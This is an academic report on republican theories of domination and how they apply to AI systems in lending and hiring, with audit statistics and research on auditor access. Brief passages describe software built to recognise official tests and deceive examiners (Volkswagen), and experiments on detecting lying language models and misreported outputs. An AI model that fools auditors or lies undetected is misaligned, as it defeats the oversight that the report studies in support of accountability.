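Lovett and Pettit disagree most sharply about what makes power arbitrary. Both think predictable power can be arbitrary, since a slave may be able to predict his master's behaviour perfectly. In his 2010 book, Lovett treats power as non-arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. For Pettit, power is non-arbitrary when the people under it control it, either directly, as Andrea controls Bob's use of the key, or through institutions in which they share equally.

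In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), Lovett tests his own view with a hard case. One group in a society holds nearly all the power and uses it for its own benefit. The others cannot overthrow this group, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees because the rules would still favour it. On Lovett's procedural reading, domination has decreased. He even accepted that apartheid might cease to be domination if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive.

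Many readers will take the apartheid example as a refutation. But the democratic reading also has a serious problem, because hardly any citizen of a large state meaningfully controls it. If Pettit says a fair share of control is enough, he needs a theory of fairness to determine who is dominated, and he wants to define domination without one. His answer is a "tough-luck test". People who lose out from a public decision should have good reason to think they were unlucky under a system they jointly control, and that the result did not depend on officials' hostility towards them.

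The two readings can lead to different conclusions about an expert check on power. If an auditor confirms every year that our bank applies its published cut-off to everyone alike, and a regulator fines the bank for any departure, the bank's power becomes much less arbitrary on the procedural reading, even though applicants had no say in the cut-off. Pettit's distinction between two powers of government shows what the democratic reading would add. Rule-of-law constraints can remove a government's "discriminatory" power to single people out, but they leave its "discretionary" power to choose which uniform laws to impose. Likewise, the auditor has stopped the bank from treating similar applicants differently, but the bank still chooses the cut-off.

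Republican theorists generally accept that experts may exercise discretion on the public's behalf, so the democratic reading does not require borrowers to vote on each audit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, whose discretion does not reduce freedom so long as it remains answerable for pursuing publicly known goals by permitted means. An auditor could meet the democratic standard in the same way by applying criteria that a legislature sets and can revise, but not by applying criteria that lenders write for themselves, however faithfully it does so.

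Christopher McCammon's idea of "deliberatively isolated" power explains why both readings seem partly right. Someone has such power when only their own view of what should happen limits what they do. A published rule makes an individual loan officer's power less isolated, but the lenders may still have written that rule among themselves. Enforcing known rules therefore achieves something on either reading, and on the democratic one it leaves the rule-makers to deal with. (The auditor's own power needs a check as well.)

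On either reading, an audit does little to reduce domination if the bank can cancel it at will. Pettit insists that only external checks can contain domination, because a person who now thinks it wrong to interfere may later do so out of weakness or malice. Even if the managers who commission the audit are sincere, their successors may not be.

### Whether only the probability of interference matters

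Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that republicans have merely found an obscure way to discuss how secure people are against interference. If the master is certain never to use the whip, they see no further loss of freedom to explain. A simplified calculation brings out the disagreement:

chance of interference = chance that the bank wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it wants to

Suppose a kindly, unsupervised bank has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to treat an applicant unfairly. Nothing would stop it, so her risk of unfair treatment is 1 per cent. A second applicant faces the same risk from a hostile, strictly supervised bank that has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to treat her unfairly and a 2 per cent chance of getting away with it. If only the overall probability matters, the two applicants are equally free. A republican would say that the first is much more exposed,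 because her safety depends almost entirely on the bank's wishes.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans neglect probability. They say that protecting someone means making the powerful party less likely to interfere, whatever it happens to want, which concerns the second factor in the calculation. Pettit adds that a person under another's power has a reason for concern that would remain however unlikely the other became to use that power. Republicans want to reduce the master's power, whereas someone who cares only about the calculation's total could just as well try to make him kinder.

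This reply shows that domination is a distinct idea, but it does not settle how much protection is enough. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would. Republicans answer that the criminal law would punish an attack, so he cannot attack with impunity. But the law only deters him, and the strength of that deterrent depends on how severe and how likely the penalty is. At some point republicans have to say that the risk is low enough, and the eyeball test leaves that to local judgments about when fear is reasonable. A regulator could use the theory to decide whether to audit a bank more or less often, but not to decide how often is enough.

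### Whether a coalition can always dominate

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters who can interfere with him only if at least two of them act together. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, so the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. In another, all three are kind. Only the first master's intentions have changed, and Pettit says that kind intentions do not make anyone free. The slave would still be wise to flatter all three. Simpson concludes that they dominate him jointly, and that everyone in society is in his position, because enough other people could always combine against them.

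Simpson then turns to politics. Pettit relies on citizens to resist a state that abuses its power. Simpson argues that citizens strong enough to do that are also strong enough to crush any individual, so each citizen is dominated by either the state or the people.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might act together do not yet have the ability to do so. They describe a woman who jogs through a park near many houses. Two of her neighbours may each want to attack her but need the other's help. They have no joint power over her unless both know they share this wish and both can see a way to act on it. Lovett and Pettit contrast her with an African American who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help, so they dominate him even if nobody speaks. Pettit makes a similar point about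 citizens. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

The reply refutes the claim that republican freedom is impossible. It is less convincing in small groups, where people could easily discover each other's wishes. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave with three masters may have good reason to be afraid even if the masters cannot yet coordinate. They call this a danger of future domination, but the slave would have to behave in much the same way as if he were already dominated.

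Simpson's most troubling example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "Untouchables", who draws water from a well in a village where people used to lynch Dalits for doing so. The villagers have since rejected caste. On Lovett and Pettit's account, he is free if no attacker could now count on support. But an attacker would lack support only because the other villagers have changed their minds. Freedom therefore seems to depend more on other people's convictions than Pettit implies when he insists on external checks, and Simpson concludes that it needs civic virtue as well as institutions.

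His objection does little to excuse a bank or a technology company, because each is already an organised group with managers, shared plans and ways of carrying them out. Nobody needs to speculate about whether its members could act together.

### Whether social structures dominate

Dorothea Gädeke argues, against Pettit and Lovett, that domination comes from laws and norms that give people unequal standing, and that a momentary advantage is not enough. Suppose a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. For a moment the robber has unchecked power over his victim, but it would be odd to call him the dominator, because the law treats him as property and protects the slaveholder. Rafeeq Hasan goes further and denies that individuals as such dominate anyone.

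Nineteenth-century labour republicans made a related criticism of capitalism. A worker without land or tools could leave any particular employer, but she still had to work for someone. Similarly, our applicant may be able to choose her lender but have no realistic way to start work without a loan.

Pettit and Lovett reply that structures make domination possible, but particular people or organisations do the dominating. Marriage law once gave husbands power over their wives, and the husbands held that power whether they wanted it or not. Lovett and Pettit accept that such structures dominate "in a derived sense". This account works well where the structure puts a recognisable agent in charge, but less well if several banks, without consulting one another, each decide that people like our applicant are a poor risk. Lovett and Pettit treat consumers who jointly move a price as a mere multitude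 with no common purpose, and by the same reasoning these banks would not dominate her together. Yet if every bank turns her down, she may be excluded just as completely as if one lender had planned it.

Bernd Hoeksema, whose 2023 article defends a "radical republicanism", argues that domination online calls for a structural account instead of one centred on individual agents. Warehouse and delivery work shows the appeal of such an account, because software can make decisions about workers without a human supervisor. Yanis Varoufakis describes algorithms that assign the workload, cut the hours of anyone who falls behind and sometimes dismiss them, and he says the workers usually have no way to contest what the software does.

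Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram are more hopeful about the absence of a human decision-maker. As Hamilton reports, they argue that an algorithm cannot dominate because it has no will of its own, and that replacing officials' discretion with software may reduce domination. But they say that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may simply transmit the will of its creators. On that account, the managers who chose the warehouse software and could change its settings do dominate the workers.

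Hamilton's own examples come from advertising and social media, and some are minor. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Like the slave, he changes his behaviour because of a power he cannot control. But so little is at stake that the comparison risks what critics call "cheap domination", a use of the word so broad that it no longer identifies a serious wrong. The warehouse example is much stronger because those workers depend on the system for their income.

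The structural objection remains the hardest to answer because it concerns cases where, on an agent-centred theory, nobody can be held to account. Pettit partly answers it by observing that people can complain without identifying a culprit. They can address their complaint to the state, which may have done nothing wrong except fail to change the laws that leave them exposed. Maas (2025) accordingly applies both the agent-centred and the structural view to AI in *Freedom in the Digital Age*. An auditor usually examines one organisation at a time, so several banks could each pass an audit while our applicant still had nowhere to borrow.

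## The argument that unaccountable AI development dominates people

Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, applies the agent-centred view of domination to the people who build and run AI systems. A bank's loan system is the main example, and external auditing is one of the two remedies. The argument has four steps:

1. Domination is subjection to a power that is both superior and unaccountable.
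2. Affected people depend on a system's developers and deployers to reach their goals, and this dependence gives the developers and deployers superior power over them.
3. Machine-learning systems are opaque and learn from data, so it is often unclear whom to hold to account for what they do, or on what grounds.
4. The development and use of these systems therefore creates a potential for domination.

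The first premise is Pettit's, and the objections to it are the general objections to republican freedom. The next two premises are claims about AI, and evidence can support or weaken them.

In *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics*, published the same year, Maas argues that Responsible AI guidelines tend to overlook this problem because most of them follow John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. Maas takes the five principles that Jobin and colleagues found most often (transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) and reads each as a way to prevent or reduce harm. This reading is slightly forced, since an applicant may want reasons for a decision that did her no harm. Maas also allows for exceptions, such as the EU expert group's principle of respect for human autonomy. But Maas does identify an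 omission, since a bank could follow such guidelines and measure its errors carefully without anyone asking who authorised it, or its vendor, to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

### How an applicant's need gives others power over her

Maas takes the link between dependence and power from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist whose analysis starts from what a person cannot do alone. For the loan applicant it goes like this:

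- The applicant (X) has a goal (G), which is to get a loan.
- Reaching G takes a particular action (A), the approval of her application.
- She cannot perform A, because she lacks the skill, resource or opportunity to do so.
- The bank (Y) can perform A.
- She therefore depends on the bank for G. Since the bank can let her reach G or stop her, it has power over her.

A loan officer with a paper ledger had the same power over applicants without machine learning. On Maas's account, an AI system gives its developers power over applicants too. The bank relies on a score that reflects the developers' choices, so the applicant depends on the developers as well as the bank.

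This extension is weaker than the original analysis. Once the system is running, its developers cannot approve or refuse this particular applicant, and they don't know she exists. They have power over kinds of applicant, such as the self-employed borrowers whose records they left out. This resembles a government's power to choose which uniform laws to impose. Developers also have this power only as long as they can change the system, so a vendor with a maintenance contract still has it, but a programmer who has left the company does not.

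Dependence can also be mutual. Pratto (2020) describes the view in social psychology that one party has power over another who needs things from it and cannot get them elsewhere, and that two parties who need each other both have power. A bank needs borrowers, but it can easily do without this one. The bank's power is superior because losing her costs it the profit on a single loan, while a refusal may end her plan to work for herself.

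Maas anticipates the objection that so many people shape a system that no individual's influence amounts to power, and replies that the claim concerns all of them together. This reply works for a bank and its vendor, which have a contract and a common plan, but less well for volunteers who wrote open-source software that the vendor happened to use. Maas mentions such software as a normal part of credit scoring, but the volunteers share no purpose with the bank, and on Lovett and Pettit's account an uncoordinated multitude does not dominate anyone. The argument would be easier to defend if it named the organisations that can still alter or withdraw the system.

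### Whether she can go to another bank

Maas agrees with Lovett that being able to borrow elsewhere reduces domination. *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics* measures dependence by "exit costs", meaning what a person thinks she would lose by leaving. Its main case is Facebook. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook users' data to target political advertising. Users who objected could close their accounts, but the people they wanted to reach were still on Facebook, so threatening to leave was a poor way to hold the company to account.

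Banks have no such network effect. How much an applicant loses by leaving one depends on whether the next will judge them afresh, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), shared models and datasets are increasingly common in lending, employment, healthcare and criminal justice, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the effect of sharing on standard fairness datasets and found that systems with shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same individuals. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same large pre-trained model, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also make firms' decisions worse overall,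 even if that algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would have used alone.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, the screening company whose commissioned audit caused the dispute described earlier. The data cover about 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned their results into a recommendation to the employer. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get further.

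The researchers compared the share of people whom every model rejected with the share expected by chance. If three employers independently reject 40, 50 and 60 per cent of applicants, then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of those who apply to all three will be rejected every time. At pymetrics the average rejection rate was 41.8 per cent. If rejections were independent, about 3 per cent of people with four applications would be rejected every time, but 10 per cent were. The 3 per cent estimate is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for that variation, was also too low at every number of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation.

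Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same comparison on an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rejections matched chance almost exactly. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of relying on one vendor. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kline and colleagues wrote their applications to be about equally appealing, so the pool contained no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ, and some of the excess might have appeared even if 156 separate managers had judged them. Another part probably comes from the games. Pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against her at several employers.

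A simulation suggests that total exclusion was rare. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least favoured applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But people cannot apply everywhere, and when the researchers limited applicants to positions that similar applicants had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

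Being able to apply elsewhere therefore reduces people's dependence by less than the number of employers suggests. It is unclear how far this applies to loans. Lenders have a better reason to agree with one another, because someone who cannot repay one bank probably cannot repay the next. Creel and Hellman, whose work *Algorithmic Pluralism* discusses, hold that exclusion on this scale is unfair to people even when the system is accurate overall. A republican would ask whether the applicant can challenge the score that all the banks rely on.

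### Whether nobody can answer for a system that learns

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they had some control over what it did. The maker of a learning system does not write its rules, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict them, so it seems unfair to blame either. Maas gives the example of a loan system that learned to refuse people from a certain postal code, a rule no programmer chose.

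Several philosophers reject this conclusion. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that we hold people responsible in more than one way, and that we can still demand reasons or improvements from someone who did not control the outcome. Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps would be a serious problem even if they existed. John Danaher thinks some gaps may be welcome, because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. A simpler objection is that a developer who cannot predict what a system will learn still knows that it is unpredictable, and is responsible for releasing it anyway.

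Maas does not need to win this debate for the argument to hold. A forum can question a bank before anyone decides who deserves blame, and employers already answer for staff mistakes they could not have foreseen. Maas observes that if a bank made one person responsible for all the system's output, there would be at least some legal accountability. If so, accountability is missing because the bank has failed to appoint anyone or the law has failed to require it, not because learning algorithms make it impossible.

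Appointing a responsible manager would not be enough, however. If the manager can say only that the model gave a low score, the applicant has somebody to complain to but still no explanation. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. The closest to this problem is the public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions made about them. The gap varies from place to place. American lenders, for example, must give their main reasons for a refusal, so they are not wholly unaccountable.

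### Opacity that companies choose

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the lack of explanation is less of a technical problem than Maas suggests. They distinguish technical opacity from deliberate opacity, which companies usually defend by claiming trade secrecy or by warning that applicants will "game" the system. Even if nobody can follow a model's calculations, its owner can disclose how often it errs, what data it learned from and which facts it uses. A company could publish the model's error rates and show its code only to a regulator.

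Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that companies have reasons for secrecy. Disclosure can discourage innovation, and some applicants would use it to obtain loans they should not get. But an organisation that asks for secrecy also benefits if nobody discovers that its system is poor, so Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to treat claims that secrecy is needed as open to rebuttal. They also define gaming narrowly, so an applicant who pays off her debts after learning that they count against her is not gaming the system.

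Machine learning by itself no longer prevents people from holding anyone to account, which weakens one premise of the argument. But the complaint becomes stronger, because a bank that could explain its system and refuses is using its power to avoid questions, and the applicant's chance of an answer depends on the bank's goodwill.

### People whom the system does not target

Maas defines "end-users" as the people at whom the system is directed. In a footnote, Maas says that a credit score relates directly to the applicant and only indirectly to her family, who will also suffer if she loses a mortgage. The definition excludes her family, but Castelfranchi's analysis also applies to her husband if his goal is to live in the house, because he too needs the bank's approval.

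Other people fall outside both the definition and the analysis. In 2018 one of Uber's automated vehicles killed a person. A pedestrian crossing the road needs nothing from Uber except to be left alone, so it is odd to say she depends on the company to reach a goal. Yet Uber has more power over her than any bank does. In such cases the argument would do better to start from Pettit's idea of a capacity to interfere, because dependence explains the power of those who hand out loans, jobs and benefits, but not of those whose systems act on people who never asked for anything.

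Maas's 2025 dissertation widens the group to include indirect end-users and society at large. Maas argues in the final chapter that "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a modern digital society, because the law usually lets companies release new technology first and deal with objections later. This argument covers the pedestrian, but it covers everyone else to much the same degree, so it gives an auditor little guidance on whose complaints should come first.

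### What the word "potential" concedes

Maas concludes in the 2022 paper that there is a "potential" for domination, and stresses the word. The word is a little confusing, because power can dominate people even when nobody uses it. Maas is hedging about whether the conditions for domination hold in a given case, and how strongly. That depends on how many banks there are, whether the applicant wants spare cash or a home for her family, and whether anyone at the bank answers for the system.

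On this reading, the argument shows what to look for when judging whether AI developers dominate people, but not that they do so in general. The dissertation makes the stronger claim that such domination occurs where AI operates in core sectors such as healthcare and public administration. Maas supports this claim by adding social structures that strengthen developers and make it harder for others to challenge them. The evidence on hiring partly fits the stronger claim, but it would still need to be established sector by sector, because a small lender under close supervision is not in the same position as a country's only benefits agency.

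### Why Maas turns to external checks

The two ways to end domination on this account are to equalize the parties' power and to make the superior power accountable. Maas rejects the first as unrealistic because everyone would have to take part as developer, deployer and end-user, and most people have neither the knowledge nor the wish to do so.

This argument dismisses equality too quickly. People can become less dependent on a bank without learning to write code. A public lender, a limit on how many banks may use the same vendor, or a borrowers' association that bargains over terms would each narrow the difference in power without removing it. Since domination comes in degrees, narrowing the difference would reduce it. The dissertation later considers other forms of ownership for AI. Accountability may still be the most practical remedy, but Maas has not shown that it is the only one.

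Maas argues for external accountability mechanisms, alongside design methods that give affected people a part in development. Maas's reason is that guidelines and internal controls leave power with those who already have it, and only an external check makes those who shape a system answerable to those who live with the results. Maas supports this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in the company's cars cheated emissions tests. The example fits the argument imperfectly, because the software was designed to recognise official tests and so deceived outside examiners as well. Other outsiders exposed the deception by measuring emissions on the road, a kind of check that the company had not prepared for.

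Another of Maas's examples suggests that a check on power does not always have to be external. A museum guard throws out a visitor who has done nothing wrong. The visitor complains to the manager, and if the manager holds the guard to account, the guard's power is not arbitrary. The manager works for the museum, but the complaint succeeds because the visitor can start it and the manager can overrule the guard. The visitor would need an outsider only if the museum itself were at fault. Conversely, a consultancy that reports in confidence to the bank is external, but it gives the applicant nothing she can use.

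### What the economic research shows about audits

Maas cites work by Kleinberg, Rambachan and others as showing that external audits lead to less discriminatory results. One of these works, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020), argues only that algorithms could "potentially" make discrimination easier to detect, given the right legal changes, because they force people to specify what they want much more precisely than human decisions do.

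*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal model of a regulator overseeing many firms that select people from a pool. Some of the firms are prejudiced against one group. The regulator can decide only which facts about applicants the firms may use, and some discrimination remains whatever she chooses. Allowing few facts makes the firms' predictions less accurate, while allowing many lets a prejudiced lender, for example, pick facts that predict group membership well but repayment poorly.

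Suppose instead that the firms use algorithms and must give the regulator their training data, training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator can then see which facts predict repayment. She permits those and bans the use of group membership, so the prejudiced lenders make the same decisions as the others and discrimination falls to zero. But if the firms disclose only the decision rule, nothing improves, because the regulator can see that a lender uses a certain fact but cannot tell whether it has a good reason to.

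These results are theorems about an ideal audit, and the paper includes no data on actual audits. The model assumes that the regulator and the firms agree on what to predict, that people with the same relevant characteristics repay equally often whatever their group, and that the data reveal the true relationship between those characteristics and repayment. The first assumption has failed in practice. Rambachan and colleagues mention a healthcare tool that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of treating patients, which mattered to the provider, rather than how ill they were.

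For Maas's purposes, the work supports access more than it supports using outsiders, because the same outside regulator is fully effective with full disclosure and ineffective with partial disclosure. The model also measures discrimination rather than domination, so its lenders could all treat groups identically while giving applicants no way to question a refusal. It also implies that an algorithm open to inspection is easier to hold to account than a loan officer's private judgment, which is in tension with the premise about opacity.

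### Five conditions for a check that reduces domination

Maas says that external checks are necessary but leaves open what they should look like. This report reconstructs the conditions below, which Maas does not list, from the argument and the objections to it.

1. **The organisation cannot decline the check.** If the bank can cancel an audit, the applicant is protected only for as long as the bank is willing.
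2. **The checker does not depend on the organisation.** By Castelfranchi's reasoning, an auditor who needs the bank's fees or permission is under the bank's power.
3. **The checker can see what matters.** In the model of Rambachan and colleagues, an audit limited to the decision rule achieves nothing.
4. **The findings reach the people affected.** An applicant cannot contest a fault that only the bank and its auditor know about.
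5. **The findings lead to consequences that affected people can set in motion.** The museum visitor was protected because a complaint obliged somebody to act. If only the regulator can start proceedings, the applicant depends on the regulator's goodwill as well as the bank's.

Three kinds of check on the bank show how differently they can score.

| Condition | Consultancy hired by the bank | Newspaper investigation | Regulator in the model of Rambachan and colleagues |
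|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be declined | No | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
| Independent of the bank | Doubtful, since the bank pays | Usually | Yes, by assumption |
| Sees what matters | As far as the contract allows | Seldom | Yes, with full disclosure |
| Findings reach affected people | Only if the bank agrees | Yes | Not part of the model |
| Affected people can trigger consequences | No | Only if a court or regulator will take up their complaint | No, the regulator acts alone |

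The last condition is the most open to dispute. Lovett's procedural reading would require only that consequences reliably follow, whoever starts them. Pettit's democratic reading requires more, but it doesn't require that every refused applicant be able to order an audit. A right to sue might be enough, or a rule that the regulator must investigate after a certain number of complaints.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and they can conflict. A company may show an auditor more of its system in return for a promise to publish less, which helps the auditor but leaves the applicant with less information. An auditor with a legal right of access does not have to make that bargain.

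## What an auditor must see, and how an audit can be misled

An auditor with a legal right of access still has to decide what to ask for. The usual question about lending and hiring systems is whether they favour one group over another. Comparing approval counts for each group can establish that a gap exists, but an auditor can learn little from those counts about what caused the gap or whether it is unfair.

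### An approval gap in numbers

Suppose our bank's system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one gives the impact ratio:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The auditor first has to rule out chance, because even a system that treated both groups alike would rarely approve exactly the same share of each. The standard error measures how large a gap chance typically produces:

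standard error = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall approval rate (0.51), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. With only 50 applicants per group, the standard error is 0.10, so the gap of 0.18 is 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7 times in 100, which is too often for most statisticians to rule out chance. With 1,000 applicants per group, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the same gap is about 8 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce.

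A large sample can mislead if it comes from the wrong people. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 auditors who each tested the same language model with their own collection of online comments. When the collections were similar, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates of the gap between two groups spanned 0.14. When the collections differed greatly, the estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. An auditor who took all of our bank's applications from one branch could make the same mistake.

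Even with a sound sample, an auditor can't tell from approval rates alone why they differ between groups. Suppose the bank approves 70 per cent of applications for small loans and 20 per cent of those for large loans, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If 800 people in group A ask for small loans and 200 for large ones, the bank approves 560 + 40 = 600 of them. If 440 people in group B ask for small loans and 560 for large ones, it approves 308 + 112 = 420. The ratio of group B's approvals to group A's is 0.70, although the bank treats the groups identically at each loan size. The difference in the loans they ask for may be innocent, or the bank's staff may have steered group B towards large loans.

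The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 600 people in each group would repay. If the system approves 540 of them in group A and 400 in group B, it wrongly refuses 60 people in group A and 200 in group B. But if only 420 people in group B would repay and the system approves 378 of them, it wrongly refuses one in ten of the people who would repay in each group. In both cases, the remaining approvals go to people who won't repay. The bank's records may not show which case is true, because they don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

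Whether 0.70 is too low depends on the standard. Many auditors treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, following the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines for hiring. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, uses 0.80 as a benchmark rather than a legal test, and points out that EU and Spanish law contain no equivalent number. It is also an odd target, because our bank could reach it either by approving 60 more people in group B or by refusing 75 more in group A, and the second option would help nobody.

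### Outputs, internals and the records around them

An auditor needs more than a count of decisions to answer the questions that the ratio leaves open. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access an auditor might have, taking most of its terms from software testing.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. She could submit two invented loan applications that differ only in the postal code and see whether the decision changes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. The auditor can also easily submit the same input to software many times.

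Black-box tests are much better at finding faults than at showing that none exist. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible applications, so she may miss a rare fault. She also cannot examine the system's parts separately, so she may not discover that a filter added after the scoring model is causing the refusals. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based on outputs alone often fail to identify which facts caused a decision.

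White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's internals, meaning its learned parameters and the calculations it makes with them, and train it further on new examples. She can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, which is a far more efficient way to find failures than guessing. She can also test what information the model carries. If no analysis of its internal calculations could recover an applicant's ethnic group, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't use it than any number of test applications. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting internals are still imperfect. They call intermediate levels of access "grey-box". At our bank, an auditor who could see scores as well as decisions would know how far below the cut-off a rejected applicant scored.

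The auditor can't learn why the bank chose that cut-off, or whether loan officers override it, just by inspecting the model. She also needs access to source code, documents, training data, records of use, the company's own test results and its technical staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. This level bears most directly on accountability because it concerns what people decided and knew. An internal report might show that the vendor had noticed the missing records of self-employed borrowers and released the system anyway. But the company writes its own documents, and an auditor often cannot verify what it reports, so Biswas and colleagues trust only the answers she collects herself. The different levels of access are therefore most useful together, when she can compare the documents with the system's behaviour.

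When Casper and colleagues wrote, publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading AI models had mostly relied on black-box access. Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that outside evaluators still often had limited access, information and time.

### How much extra access improves an audit

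Companies have sometimes argued that auditors don't need access to a system's internals. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

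In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much of each resource an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work. They varied how much of the target system a probe could see, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was, using size to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and traced which combinations performed equally well. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and deep access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

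| Auditor's task | Systems tested | With outputs only | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the approval gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Quite accurate, given 100 queries and a large probe | More queries and a larger probe |
| Notice when a developer reports the system's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | No better than guessing | Access to internals |
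| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models | Fairly good, but uneven between models | One layer of internals, then more examples |

More queries reduced the average error for the approval gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, while access to internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is calculated entirely from outputs. On this narrow task, the experiment gives some support to the view that auditors don't need to look inside the system, although it did not test access to source code.

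That view is wrong for the second task, where a probe that saw only the final decisions scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the scores and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. At that level, an auditor with full access to internals would still miss many false answers.

A lie-detection probe given one internal layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, slightly better than one given 3,000 examples and no internals. A probe given both the internal layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind of lie. Extra examples often made this worse, probably because the probes learned features peculiar to one kind of lie. An auditor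 with deep access and a detector with excellent test results could therefore still be wrong about the system in use.

The first two tasks used artificial data with only five facts about each case, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the probes, which an auditor at a real bank would not. So the experiments are better evidence of which resource matters for each question than of how much of it an auditor needs.

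### Five years of decisions at a public employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit shows what an auditor can learn from records without seeing inside the software. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers, and its staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell, from the audit organisation Eticas, examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. An EU research grant paid for the work, and the agency cooperated.

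Galdón-Clavell followed candidates through seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses search terms, runs the search, receives profiles and picks a shortlist. The employer makes the final choice from that shortlist. The audit compared groups at successive stages and separately by salary, sector, working hours and age. It also compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce.

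Overall, the process appeared to treat women fairly. They made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But the shortlists differed between types of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
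| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In our loan example, an overall gap disappeared once the auditor separated small loans from large ones. In Barcelona the reverse happened, and gaps appeared in the better-paid and more secure jobs. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and a salary gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

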